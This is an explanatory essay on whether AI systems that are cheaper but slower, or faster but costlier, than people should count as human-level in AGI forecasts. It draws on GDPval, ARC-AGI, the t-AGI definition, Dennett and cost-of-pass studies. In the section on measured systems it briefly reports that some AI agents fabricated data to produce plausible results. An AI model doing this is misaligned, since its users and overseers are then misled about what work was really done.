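# Cost and speed in the definition of human-level AI: how forecasts should treat systems that are cheaper but slower, or faster but costlier

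## The four combinations of cost and speed

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) loosely means a machine that can do roughly everything a person can do with their mind. The term is closely related to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and it comes up most often when researchers in surveys and forecasters on public prediction sites estimate the year such a machine will exist. Two of them can give years a decade apart even if they expect the same machines to be built in between, because they disagree about which of those machines count as human-level.

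Some of that disagreement concerns skills. AI systems acquire skills unevenly, so a machine that has every human skill will be far better than people at some of them, as computers already are at arithmetic. Some of it concerns money. Katja Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, pointed out that people use "human-level" both for a machine that reproduces human thinking whatever it costs to run (human-level at any cost) and for one that does so for what a person would cost (human-level at human cost). The first could plausibly arrive years before the second, and Grace thought it should arguably cause much less economic excitement. She thought people often picture the two arrivals as a single event because they lack separate concepts for them.

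*Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page from AI Impacts, the research project for which Grace was writing, adds speed to the definition. Its permissive sense covers a machine that can reproduce a person at any cost and any speed, even for ten billion dollars a year. The strict sense requires a machine to be as cheap as a human and usable in the same situations. Speed matters for the second condition, because a machine that needs a month to answer a customer's question cannot replace the clerk at the counter, however cheap it is. AI Impacts gives no figure for how slow is too slow, but warns that an early system might be both expensive by the hour and much slower than a person. These two handicaps multiply, so a machine that costs a hundred times as much per hour and needs ten times as many hours costs a thousand times as much for the finished job.

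### Two ratios at the same quality

That multiplication is a good reason to compare finished tasks instead of hours. The cost ratio is the price or running cost of using the AI for a task, divided by the cost of having a person do the same task at the same quality. The time ratio is the elapsed time the AI takes, divided by the elapsed time a person takes. A ratio below 1 favours the AI.

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives a formal version of the cost comparison in a note on metrics of model ability. Pick a target quality q. Let A(q) be the least an AI agent must spend to reach q, and H(q) the least a person must spend. Then:

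cost ratio = A(q) / H(q)

METR uses the inverse of this fraction, which it calls "human-relative cost at fixed score", so a higher value is better for the agent. Spending can be measured in money or time, and when both quantities are in days, the fraction is a time ratio. The cost and time ratios should come from the same run of the system, since its cheapest run may not be its fastest.

If the agent never reaches q, A(q) has no finite value, so the agent has no cost ratio, even if its attempts cost very little. The ratio can also vary with q. METR (2026), in its work on the "expenditure horizon", reports that current agents outperform people on small budgets but do worse than them on large ones, so the same agent can have a cost ratio below 1 for a modest result and above 1 for an ambitious one.

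Comparing systems at the same quality separates cost and speed from the question of whether slightly worse work can count as human-level. AI Impacts, for example, imagines machines that replace every hairdresser and give slightly worse but very cheap haircuts. Comparing prices can't settle whether those machines are human-level. Quality should also include reliability. METR notes that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%.

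### One report, four possible machines

Suppose a person writes a report in 40 hours of work, charges $4,000 and delivers it 7 days after the client asks. A cheap-but-slow AI system produces an equally good report for $400 but delivers it after 35 days, so its cost ratio is 400/4,000, or 0.1, and its time ratio is 35/7, or 5. A fast-but-expensive AI system produces an equally good report in 1 day for $12,000, which gives a cost ratio of 3 and a time ratio of 1/7.

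Swapping the prices and delivery times between the two systems produces the remaining combinations.

| | Delivers in 1 day (time ratio 1/7) | Delivers in 35 days (time ratio 5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Charges $400 (cost ratio 0.1)** | Cheaper and faster | Cheap but slow |
| **Charges $12,000 (cost ratio 3)** | Fast but expensive | Costlier and slower |

Two of the four combinations are easy to classify. A machine that does the job as well as a person for $400 in a day meets any cost or speed requirement that a person meets. A machine that takes 35 days and costs $12,000 is human-level only under a definition that sets no limit on cost or time. It would prove that a machine can do the work, but a client who could hire a person would have no commercial reason to use it.

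The dispute is about the other two combinations. The slow system saves the client $3,600 but takes 28 days longer than the person. The fast system delivers the report 6 days sooner than the person but costs $8,000 more. Whether either trade is worthwhile depends on the client's needs. A client who needs the report for a board meeting next week has no use for the slow system, while a client who wants it some time this year has little reason to pay for the fast one.

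Multiplying the two ratios into one score assumes that halving the price is worth exactly as much as halving the wait for every client and every task, and there is no reason to believe that. The product is 0.5 for the slow system and about 0.43 for the fast one, so by this score both would beat the person.

Hourly prices are no better as a shortcut. The person earns $100 an hour. If the machines run around the clock, the slow system costs about 48 cents an hour and the fast one $500. The blog post *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab* suggests that a human-level AGI at $1,000 an hour would be a "laboratory curiosity", while one at $1 an hour would be "profoundly transformative". By that standard the slow system is transformative, even though it takes five weeks to do what a person does in one. The post lists speed as a separate parameter from cost, and this example supports that choice.

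### Where measured systems fall

Most published comparisons seem to put AI in the cheaper-and-faster cell if quality is ignored. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 human workers with four AI agent set-ups on 16 work tasks, from data analysis to design. The agents finished 88.3% to 96.6% faster and cost 90.4% to 96.2% less, which gives time ratios of roughly 0.03 to 0.12 and cost ratios of 0.04 to 0.10. But the agents' work was worse, and some of them fabricated data to produce a plausible result. Because the ratios do not hold quality fixed, they cannot show that the agents belong in that cell.

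An AI system's measured advantage in speed and cost can change once the quality of its work is counted. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks from 44 occupations. On 220 of the tasks, a human expert took 404 minutes and cost $361 on average. GPT-5 was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper, counting only the time and cost of running the model. But expert graders preferred its work to the human's only 39% of the time.

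Patwardhan and colleagues therefore also modelled a workflow in which an expert reviews the model's attempt and, if it falls short, does the whole task themselves. The expected time is the sum of the model's running time, the review time, and the chance of failure multiplied by the human's full time. For GPT-5 that is about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. The time ratio rises from about 0.01 to 0.89, and the cost ratio from about 0.002 to 0.85. These higher ratios describe the model and its reviewer together, not the model alone.

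The older model GPT-4o has the largest raw speed and cost advantages of the four models in the comparison, at 327 times faster and 5,172 times cheaper than the expert. But it won only 12.5% of the time, and the same workflow takes about 464 minutes. That gives a time ratio of 1.15 and a cost ratio of 1.11, which puts it in the costlier-and-slower cell.

The calculation counts no time or cost for reviewing the human's work, which makes the models look worse, and it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which makes them look better. Better models will lower the ratios, but only to a point if the review stays the same. Even with GPT-5's running time and a win rate of 100%, the time ratio would be about 0.28, because the review alone takes 109 minutes.

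ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes a real fast-but-expensive case, or something close to one, from December 2024. A preview of OpenAI's o3 model was tested on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles that ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle to solve. In its lighter configuration, the model scored 75.7%, took 1.3 minutes per puzzle and cost $26 per puzzle, at prices that ARC Prize revised a year later. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of how people perform on these puzzles, found that they took an average of 6 minutes 39 seconds on the benchmark's evaluation tasks. The cost ratio is therefore about 5 and the time ratio about 0.2.

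The heavier configuration used 172 times as much computation and scored 87.5%, at $4,560 and 13.8 minutes a puzzle. That is around 900 times the human cost and about twice the human time, which moves the same model into the costlier-and-slower cell. These ratios are rough because the human times come from a different set of puzzles, and nobody matched the model's scores to those of the people who were paid or timed.

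Cases like this may be rare at present. Tom Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents can generally either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all, with relatively few tasks in between. If he is right, few cases fall in the bottom row of the table. But he offers this as a reading of current evidence, and it may not hold for the systems that forecasts are about.

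Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives a reason why the first human-level systems might cost more than the equivalent human labour for a while. Developers can make a model more capable by letting it use more computation on each task, but each tenfold increase can multiply the cost of using it by up to ten. Since AI is far ahead of people at some tasks and far behind at others, the essay suggests asking, for each job, whether the first systems that do it better than people will cost more or less than the wages for it.

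None of the measurements above falls in the cheap-but-slow cell. For that one, the $400 report has to serve.

### Why a forecaster has to choose

A client can weigh price and delivery date case by case, but a forecaster has to fix a rule in advance, and that rule determines which machines make the forecast come true. If a forecast that covers only the report requires a machine to do it as well as a person, both mixed systems satisfy it. If the machine must also cost no more than a person charges, only the slow system qualifies. If it must instead take no more time than a person, only the fast one qualifies, and if the forecast sets both conditions, neither does.

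Suppose the faster but costlier system arrives in 2030, the cheaper but slower one in 2033, and one that is both cheaper and faster than a person in 2036. A forecaster who means human-level at any cost should answer 2030. One who sets a limit on price alone should answer 2033, and one who sets limits on both price and speed should answer 2036. All three expect the same systems in the same years, so the six-year spread in their answers comes entirely from their definitions.

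Actual definitions differ in whether they set conditions on cost and speed. For example, the definition that AI Impacts quotes from the 2016 and 2022 surveys of AI experts requires machines to do every task "better and more cheaply" than human workers, which sets a condition on cost but not on speed.

Instead of picking a single date, forecasters could map the whole rollout, from the first machine in a laboratory to wide use across the economy. *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab* recommends this because different risks become pressing at different points. For planning, that seems better. But a survey answer or a prediction that someone must eventually score still needs one rule, and even a map needs a definition for each point. Someone worried about jobs may also need a different rule from someone worried about what a single very capable machine could do. Which of the two mixed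 systems, if either, should make a forecast of human-level AI come true, and for which purposes?

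## Whether speed is part of ability

A machine that takes five weeks to write a good report can clearly write reports, but it may not be as able as a person who needs one week. There are two opposing views on this, and the choice between them matters for any forecast of when AI "can" do something.

On the deployment view, slowness doesn't count against ability:

1. A system's abilities are what it would achieve with enough resources, including time.
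2. Its price and pace depend on hardware, budgets and engineering, which can all change while its skills stay the same.
3. So a system that does everything a person does, only slowly, has human-level ability.

On the performance view, slowness can remove an ability altogether:

1. To be able to do a task is to get the result under the conditions in which the task comes up.
2. Those conditions include how long the result can wait.
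3. So a system that takes too long lacks the ability, whatever it would achieve with more time.

The disagreement is over the first premise in each list, and ordinary speech supports both premises. Most people would say that someone who takes three years to translate a novel can translate novels, but that someone who takes a minute to find the brake can't drive.

### Definitions with and without speed

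Most well-known definitions of AGI don't mention speed. METR's briefing note *AGI* lists several. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Google DeepMind's 2023 framework ranks systems by how they compare with skilled people. METR uses the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including months-long projects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, gives a definition common in expert surveys: systems that "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

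This omission only weakly supports the deployment view, because "at least as well" may already include speed. A call-centre worker who takes an hour to answer each question is not doing the job as well as a typical one.

An older definition of AGI explicitly includes speed. It comes from *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper by Mark Gubrud on how new technologies, including AGI, could change warfare. As METR quotes it, the paper defines AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that are usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Speed clearly matters in war, because a machine can't stand in for an officer if its analysis of an attack is correct but arrives a day late.

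The word "speed" in this definition is ambiguous. It could refer to the speed of individual components, and electronic ones are already far faster than the brain's. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, puts the difference between digital components and neurons at ten million times. An ordinary chip would then meet the speed requirement even if the system built from it took a month to answer a question. It is more useful to read "speed" as how quickly a system completes work, and the condition about usability supports this reading. The definition sets no limit on cost, so a fast but expensive system could satisfy it, while a cheap but slow one could not.

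*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Drawing on a psychological theory of human abilities, it divides cognition into ten components, including speed, each worth 10% of the total score.

The speed component has ten tests worth 1% each. They cover reading, writing, arithmetic, searching, moving a pointer, two kinds of comparison, two kinds of reaction time, and spotting small differences. One task is to copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds, and another is to close the tabs in a browser window one by one. A system earns the 1% for a test if its latency (the wait for one result) or its throughput (the number of results in a given period) is at least as good as the average for a well-educated adult. Time spent "thinking" counts, so a model that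 deliberates at length before returning a simple greeting loses the point.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score 3% out of a possible 10% for speed, all of it from reading, writing and arithmetic. GPT-5's total is 57% and GPT-4's is 27%, so none of the improvement came from speed. Both models score 0% on the remaining speed tests, but for different reasons. Many of these tests use images or sound, which GPT-4 couldn't handle and GPT-5 handled slowly. A score of 0% can therefore mean either that a model can't do a task or that it does the task too slowly, and the dispute is about whether to distinguish these two cases.

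Speed also matters more in this definition than its 10% weight suggests. Only a score of 100% signifies AGI, so a system that failed every speed test would not qualify even with full marks elsewhere. But the speed tests involve simple tasks that take seconds or minutes. A system that reads and reacts quickly could pass all ten and still need five weeks of drafting and checking to finish a report.

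Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as a mental ability in their definition of AGI but leave out price, which they treat as an economic matter. They include price in a separate category, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks "more effectively and affordably" than people.

That division makes more sense for people than for machines. An operator can often make a model faster by running it on better chips, without changing what it has learned, and a person has no equivalent option. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable and recommend reporting all ten component scores alongside the total. Someone who holds the deployment view could then ignore the score for speed.

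### The same program, a million times slower

Daniel Dennett's *Fast Thinking* (1987) gives an argument for the performance view. Dennett was answering the philosopher John Searle. In Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a program for handling Chinese characters, and his replies fool people outside into thinking a Chinese speaker is inside (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Chinese Room Argument*). Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for having a mind. Dennett thought it could be enough if the program ran fast enough.

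Dennett imagined two machines running the same program, one about a million times slower than the other and perhaps made of beer cans tied together with string. Both "compute the same function", so in one sense they have the same capabilities. But only the fast one can guide a body through the world, because a decision that takes it one second takes the slow machine more than eleven days. Dennett thought we could reasonably call the fast machine "literally a mind" and deny that the slow one is. He compared the slow machine to missile-defence software that has the right instructions but runs a thousand times too slowly to intercept anything.

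Dennett argued that only relative speed matters, and did not think that anything special happens above a certain speed. If the events around us unfolded a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. His argument therefore measures speed against the pace of events rather than the pace of the human brain, so a machine that takes twice as long as a person loses nothing if the situation allows three times as long.

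Searle replied in The New York Review of Books, in an exchange that followed his 1995 review of a later Dennett book. He objected that the 1987 chapter presupposes "a kind of behaviorism", on which anything that behaves as if it had mental states must have them. If he is right, no amount of speed can turn a program into a mind. But forecasts of human-level AI are mostly about what machines can do. A machine that reacts eleven days late can't drive, whether or not it has a mind, so Searle's objection doesn't affect that part of the argument.

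Hardware raises a harder problem for the performance view. Dennett cited an estimate that the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, about 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of his day. He noted that, if past trends continued, affordable hardware might close the gap within a few decades. A program too slow to steer a robot in 1987 could then gain that ability later with no change to its code. Defenders of the performance view have to say that abilities belong to a program and its hardware together. That seems acceptable, but it means that forecasting ability requires forecasting hardware progress too.

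Dennett also conceded to the deployment view that slowness would be crushing for people trying to build a working machine. But he thought it would matter little to AI as a science of the mind, because researchers could still have found the right theory of intelligence even if real computers ran too slowly to be usable.

### Tasks that cannot wait

For some tasks the performance view is clearly right, because speed is part of the result. A decision to brake is useless after the collision, and a correct diagnosis is useless after an emergency patient has died. Conversation also breaks down if each reply takes a day. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Nick Bostrom (1998) argued that the scientific community is not a superintelligence because, although it does things no individual can, nobody can have a real-time conversation with it. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise give 1% of their total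 score, outside the speed component, for spoken conversation without long delays or excessive interruptions.

Success in these tasks depends on meeting a deadline, and the ratio of machine time to human time can mislead. Suppose a hazard on the road leaves two seconds to react and a person needs one. A machine that needs 1.5 seconds has a time ratio of 1.5 but still avoids the crash. A machine that needs five seconds fails, however little it costs.

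For other tasks, such as proving a theorem or translating a novel, speed is only a convenience, because a slow system still produces the proof or the translation. A delay may cost the client money, and an ordinary report may have a hard deadline if the client needs it for a board meeting. But these costs and deadlines depend on the client, and another client could use the same result from the same system.

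Many jobs mix urgent tasks with tasks that can wait. A doctor resuscitates patients and also writes referral letters, and a slow machine could take over the letters. The wording of a definition therefore affects how fast a system must be, even if it never mentions speed. A definition that covers every human task includes driving and conversation, which have to be done quickly. One that covers only "most" tasks might accept a system that fails at all the urgent ones.

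A slow system can sometimes respond in time by preparing in advance. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a shopper stealing chewing gum from Target. An employee can step in at once, but the company may have spent months or years working out the procedures that put that employee there. A slow AI could similarly write instructions for a faster, simpler system to follow, but they would work only in situations the slow AI foresaw.

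### Exhaustive search and the need for some limit

If a task has no deadline, a forecaster might want to allow the machine unlimited time. The trouble is that unlimited time makes many problems trivial. Suppose the answer to a problem is a string of symbols, and a program can check whether any given string is correct. Then a few lines of code can solve it:

1. List every possible string, starting with the shortest.
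2. Check each one in turn.
3. Stop at the first that passes.

A program that tries every possible answer and checks each one will eventually find a correct answer if one exists. Software can check formal mathematical proofs line by line, so with unlimited time and memory this program can prove every theorem that has a proof. By that standard it is better at proving theorems than any human has ever been, and a student could write it in an afternoon. Nobody would call it human-level at mathematics, so people who talk about the ability to prove theorems must have some limit on time or memory in mind.

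The search is useless in practice because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length of the password. There are 26<sup>n</sup> possible passwords of n lower-case letters, so a machine that checks a trillion a second can try every 12-letter password in about 27 hours but needs about 630 million years for the 20-letter ones. Bostrom mentions this kind of code-breaking as a task that is easy to split between computers, but 100,000 such machines would still need about 6,300 years to try every 20-letter password.

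The argument applies only where answers can be checked reliably and failed attempts are harmless. No program can reliably check whether an essay is insightful, and a surgeon can't try every possible operation on a patient. So an ability claim with no resource limit is nearly meaningless for mathematics and code-breaking, but it can still mean something for essays and surgery.

Even where the argument works, it shows only that some time limit is needed and gives no reason to set it at the human pace. A forecaster could allow a machine 1,000 times as long as a person takes, which would be about six weeks for a one-hour task. Exhaustive search would still fail to find a 20-letter password. Allowing another factor of 1,000, or about 114 years, would let the search cover passwords only about two letters longer.

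Almost any finite limit therefore excludes exhaustive search. People who mean "human-level at any cost" can keep nearly all of that meaning if they add a very high limit. They still have to state the limit, because a real AI system that takes 5,000 times as long as a person would meet a limit of one million times human speed's duration but not a limit of 1,000 times. Exhaustive search exceeds both limits, so it doesn't help a forecaster choose between them.

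### t-AGI limits the human's time

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a definition of AGI with an explicit time limit in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. Human experts get a fixed time, t, for each task, and a system that outperforms the majority of them on most cognitive tasks counts as a "t-AGI". A 1-second AGI has to beat them at things like recognising objects. A 1-hour AGI has to beat them at taking exams, writing short articles and most tasks in white-collar jobs, and a 1-year AGI has to beat them at basically everything.

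In Ngo's definition, t is the time people are given, not the time the machine takes. He sets aside how much computation the machine uses, and in the comments below the post he confirms that the comparison is between AI with any amount of time and people with a limited amount. A 1-second AGI might therefore need an hour to recognise a falling glass. If t is 40 hours, the time the person in the earlier example spent working on the report, machines that deliver in one day, 35 days or ten years would all pass the test.

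Taken literally, this allows exhaustive search on every task whose answers a program can check. Ngo's reference to "most cognitive tasks" reduces the problem, since many tasks have no such check. He also suggests a principled way to count computation, by asking what fraction of the world's total a system needs. He expects that in most cases a system that can do a task at all will need only a negligible fraction. That limit would exclude a search lasting millions of years, but it is extremely generous. OpenAI's o3 preview would surely have stayed within it even in its heavier configuration, which cost far more than a person.

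One commenter on the post doubts that extra time helps much, arguing that if GPT-4 can't answer a question about string theory in five minutes, it probably can't in 1,000 years. That is plausible for a model that only thinks for longer. But a model that can write and run code could write the search program itself, and o3 did better on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles when it used more computation. So whether unlimited time makes a claim about AI too easy to satisfy depends on the system as well as the task.

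Ngo treats quality and speed separately in his own predictions. He expected that at the end of 2025 the best humans would still be "better (though much slower)" than neural networks at tasks such as writing novels and generating scientific breakthroughs. This separation is natural on the deployment view, because a system that writes mediocre novels quickly has not reached human level at writing novels.

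### Minds that are only faster

Ngo thinks of superintelligence as a system that beats all eight billion people working together for a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report by researchers at Google DeepMind and two universities, describes superintelligence as more intelligent and capable than large organisations of people. Neither description includes a minimum speed.

Bostrom's speed superintelligence can do just what a human mind can do, but much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces his example of a simulated brain running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, since four hours would give it about four and a half years of continuous thinking. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

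On the deployment view, such a mind has only human-level ability and runs on good hardware. On the performance view, it has abilities that no person has, because it can meet deadlines that every person would miss. To be consistent, anyone who calls this mind superintelligent because of its speed should also accept that the same mind running 10,000 times slower than a person is below human level.

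*Superintelligence 5* compares the kinds of improvement to those open to a baker, who can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones. Bostrom has a separate term, quality superintelligence, for a mind that can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. He also argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, for example if a fast mind designed a cleverer one, so in the long run they could all do the same tasks.

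A faster mind has less of an advantage when it has to wait for the outside world. If a thesis needs four years of thinking and one year of growing plants, a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster still needs slightly more than a year.

Speed also doesn't make a system affordable. In an hour of pure thinking, a system running at 10,000 times human speed does 10,000 human hours of work, which is worth $1 million at the report writer's rate of $100 an hour. The system is cheaper than people if it costs $900,000 an hour to run, but at $3 million an hour it is a fast-but-expensive system with a cost ratio of 3.

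## What to count as cost and as time

The $400 and $12,000 reports each had one price and one delivery time. A real AI system may need several attempts, a person to check its work, and months of set-up. Its ratios can be above or below 1 depending on which of these the comparison includes. Human cost and time are no simpler to measure, because wages differ between countries and a job that takes a freelancer two days may contain only six hours of work.

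### The cost of a correct result

The simplest figure is the bill for one attempt, but it makes a system that usually fails look as cheap as one that usually succeeds. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, correct for this by dividing by the success rate:

expected cost of one correct result = cost per attempt / success rate

A system that succeeds with probability R on each independent attempt needs 1/R attempts on average to succeed once. If only half of the slow system's $400 reports are good enough, a good one costs $800 on average, and the cost ratio rises from 0.1 to 0.2. If the client orders each new report only after the last one fails, the expected wait also doubles, to 70 days.

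The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. But a model that succeeds half the time may solve half of the problems every time and the other half never, in which case retrying is useless. In Erol and colleagues' results on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, OpenAI's o3-mini cost about 2 cents per attempt and got 77% of attempts right, which suggests about 3 cents per correct answer. But the average cost per problem is $2.03 if a human expert, at $20 per problem, answers those for which that is cheaper than using the model. The average would be roughly the same if the model always failed on a tenth of the problems and the expert answered those, so a few hard problems account for nearly all of the cost.

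Other success rates are ambiguous in the same way. *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI* (Thompson and Saccocio, 2026) describes a study in which experienced workers graded AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. The most capable models produced work that was usable without changes about two-thirds of the time. If every attempt at any task has a two-thirds chance of success, a firm needs 1.5 attempts per task on average. If the models always succeed on two-thirds of the tasks and always fail on the rest, the firm still needs people for a third of the tasks. As Thompson notes, a firm can't tell from the average alone which of these is true.

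The formula also assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer for free. Erol and colleagues illustrate the problem by having a small model guess at random on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. By their measure, it costs about $0.0002 per question, against $8.07 for the best of the real models. But the guesses are useless because nobody can tell which are right without already knowing the answers. The cost of each attempt should therefore include the cost of checking it. If a check costs $50 and one guess in four is right, a correct answer costs $200, well above the $58 they estimate for a human expert.

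Wang and colleagues compared freelancers with AI agents, and their cost figures cover one attempt at each task. The freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average. OpenHands, an open-source agent, cost an average of $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the underlying model. These averages include tasks that the agents failed, and the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'. Even if the agents needed three attempts for every success, they would cost only about 11% or 29% as much as the freelancers. Agents would therefore still be much cheaper on tasks they can do, before counting the cost of checking their work.

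The paper's time comparison is better matched, because the 88.3% saving covers only tasks that both sides completed. The top figure in its range of time savings, 96.6%, is the reduction in the number of actions, such as clicks and commands, so forecasts should ignore the implied time ratio of 0.03.

Work counted as "completed" may also differ in quality, because a program checked the results and could miss differences that a client would care about. When the task was to design a company's web page, two of the three freelancers made one that also worked on phones and tablets, while every agent made one for laptops only.

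### Review and repair

Programs can't check most professional work, so a person has to. OpenAI's GDPval study puts an expert review at 109 minutes and $86. The table shows how repeated attempts change GPT-5's time and cost ratios, given its 39% win rate and a human baseline of 404 minutes and $361.

| What the calculation includes | Cost | Cost ratio | Time | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | $0.76 | 0.002 | 4.5 minutes | 0.01 |
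| Repeated attempts until one wins, with free checking | $1.95 | 0.005 | 12 minutes | 0.03 |
| One attempt and a review, after which the human redoes any failure | $307 | 0.85 | 360 minutes | 0.89 |
| Repeated attempts, each with a review, until one wins | $222 | 0.61 | 291 minutes | 0.72 |

If checking is free, counting failed attempts adds little to the cost of a good result. Once a person has to review each attempt, that cost rises more than a hundredfold, and nearly all of it is the reviewer's pay. Better work from the model or quicker reviews would therefore lower the cost, but making the model cheaper to run would hardly help.

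The bottom row assumes that each retry has the same 39% chance of winning, which is doubtful if the model can't do some of the tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues think their method underrates the model, because a reviewer would improve the instructions after each failure and get faster at checking. The 109-minute figure may also be too high, because it comes from graders who were ranking two or more pieces of work.

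Requiring the model to beat the human is a strict test. When other experts rated the work that GPT-5 had lost with, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If a client had a person redo only the work rated "bad" or "catastrophic", at most 18% of tasks would need redoing, and the cost ratio for a single attempt with a review would fall to about 0.42. But the client would then be accepting some work that is worse than a person's, so the comparison would no longer be at equal quality.

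A client could also skip the review and save about $360 per task. About 3% of GPT-5's failures, or up to 1.8% of all tasks, were catastrophic, such as giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. At a rate of 1.8%, these failures would cancel the whole saving if they cost $20,000 each on average. That seems unlikely for marketing leaflets but plausible for medical records.

Repairing an agent's failed work can take much less time than redoing the whole task. One of Wang and colleagues' agents failed a data-analysis task because it got stuck trying to find the right files. When a person found them, the agent did the rest correctly, and the work took 68.7% less time than the person needed alone. This is a single example, though, and someone first has to discover where the agent got stuck.

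Checking can also take longer than doing the work. In Wang and colleagues' study, freelancers who used AI to automate a whole task were 17.7% slower than those who used no AI, partly because they had to verify and debug the output. Those who used it for individual steps were 24.3% faster. The freelancers chose how to work, and only about three of the 48 recorded workflows involved full automation, so these percentages are weak evidence about AI tools in general.

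*Tendem* (Toloka team, 2025) reports some of the few actual prices for AI work with human review, although Tendem is Toloka's own product. An AI agent does most of the work, and human experts step in and check the result. On 94 tasks, Tendem's median price was $32, against $50 for freelancers hired on Upwork. Its average price was higher than the freelancers', at $69.20 against $48, because a few difficult tasks needed a lot of human help. The ratio of Tendem's price to the freelancers' price is therefore 0.64 using medians and 1.44 using averages. The median may be more relevant to a client with one typical task, but the total bill for hundreds of tasks depends on the average.

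A comparison that includes the cost of the AI's failures should also include the cost of the person's. Graders rated 74.5% of Tendem's results as good, but only 53.2% of the freelancers'. Dividing average price by success rate gives about $93 per good result for Tendem and $90 for the freelancers, a cost ratio of 1.03.

### Set-up costs

Some costs arise once, however many tasks follow. If setting up a system costs F, and it then does N tasks at a cost of c each, the cost per task is:

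cost per task = F/N + c

Suppose the slow system needs $100,000 of set-up before it can write its $400 reports. A client who wants 10 reports pays $10,400 each, a cost ratio of 2.6. A client who wants 1,000 pays $500 each, a cost ratio of about 0.13. The system is cheaper than the person for any client who wants at least 28 reports.

MIT FutureTech's 2024 study of computer vision found that this effect ruled out most automation. The group estimated whether firms would save money by building, running and maintaining systems to do about 1,000 visual tasks in roughly 800 American occupations. At the prices of the time, the tasks worth automating accounted for only 23% of the wages paid for all those tasks. In Thompson's example, a factory that bakes 70 million loaves a year could recover the cost of a system that checks ingredients for spoilage, but a corner bakery could not.

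Rogelberg (2026), in *‘The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employee’*, cites the study to support executives who now say that AI costs more than their staff, but gives the 23% as a share of roles when it is a share of wages. The figure also comes from a time when firms had to build a vision system for each purpose. Thompson himself says that the fixed-cost barrier is lower for general-purpose language models, which firms can pay for by use. The study is good evidence that set-up costs can decide whether automation is worthwhile, but the 23% shouldn't be applied to current AI.

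Set-up costs haven't disappeared, however. TechTarget's *Is AI really cheaper than human workers?* reports a case from Eric Helmer of Rimini Street, a software support company. A drinks distributor considered using AI to cut the time it took to register new customers from two weeks to less than half a day. The projected cost was about the same as three years of labour from the existing team, and the distributor kept its people.

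If the project had gone ahead, the system would have been fast but expensive in its early years. Whether it stayed expensive would have depended on how long the distributor used it. If it had replaced the whole team and cost little to run, it would have paid for itself after three years. Anyone who includes set-up in a cost ratio therefore needs to state how many tasks or years the ratio covers.

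### Running time, elapsed time and the reviewer's time

Time also has several meanings. Suppose the fast system finishes the report in one day, but the expert who has to check it is busy for the next two days, then reviews it for four hours and delivers it at the end of the fourth day. The machine ran for 24 hours, the client waited four days, and the expert worked for four hours. The time ratio is 4/7 if we compare the client's wait with the person's seven days, or 0.1 if we compare the expert's work with the person's 40 hours of work.

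A client with a deadline cares about elapsed time, which the time ratio is meant to compare. A hospital with too few specialists may care more about how much specialist time each case uses. The machine's running time matters mainly to whoever pays for the hardware.

Studies often mix up working time and elapsed time. The 404 minutes in GDPval are the working time that experts reported, which excludes evenings, work for other clients and time in a queue. Toloka measured elapsed time, and found a median of 35 hours from posting a job on Upwork to receiving the result. This included the freelancers' "execution time", which counted any breaks they took. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that Toloka tested without human help, had a median of 0.1 hours, a time ratio of about 0.003, although graders rated only 40.4% of its results as good. If GDPval had measured elapsed time for the human experts,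 GPT-5's raw speed advantage would probably have been larger too.

Neither study's figures include the time it takes to explain a task. GDPval gives models detailed instructions and all the files they need. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse. Someone has to spend time writing detailed instructions, which a new freelancer would also need but a colleague who knows the project might not.

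### Latency and throughput

A slow system can still deliver results at a high rate if several copies run at once. Suppose a client starts one copy of the slow system every Monday, and each copy takes 35 days to write a report. After the first five weeks, five copies are always running and the client receives one report a week at $400 each. This matches the throughput of a person who writes one report a week, at a tenth of the cost, but each report still has a latency of 35 days.

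The number of copies needed follows from a simple product:

copies running = results per week × weeks per result

If each report takes five weeks, delivering one a week requires five copies of the system working in parallel. Adding copies raises throughput but doesn't reduce latency unless they can share the work on a single report.

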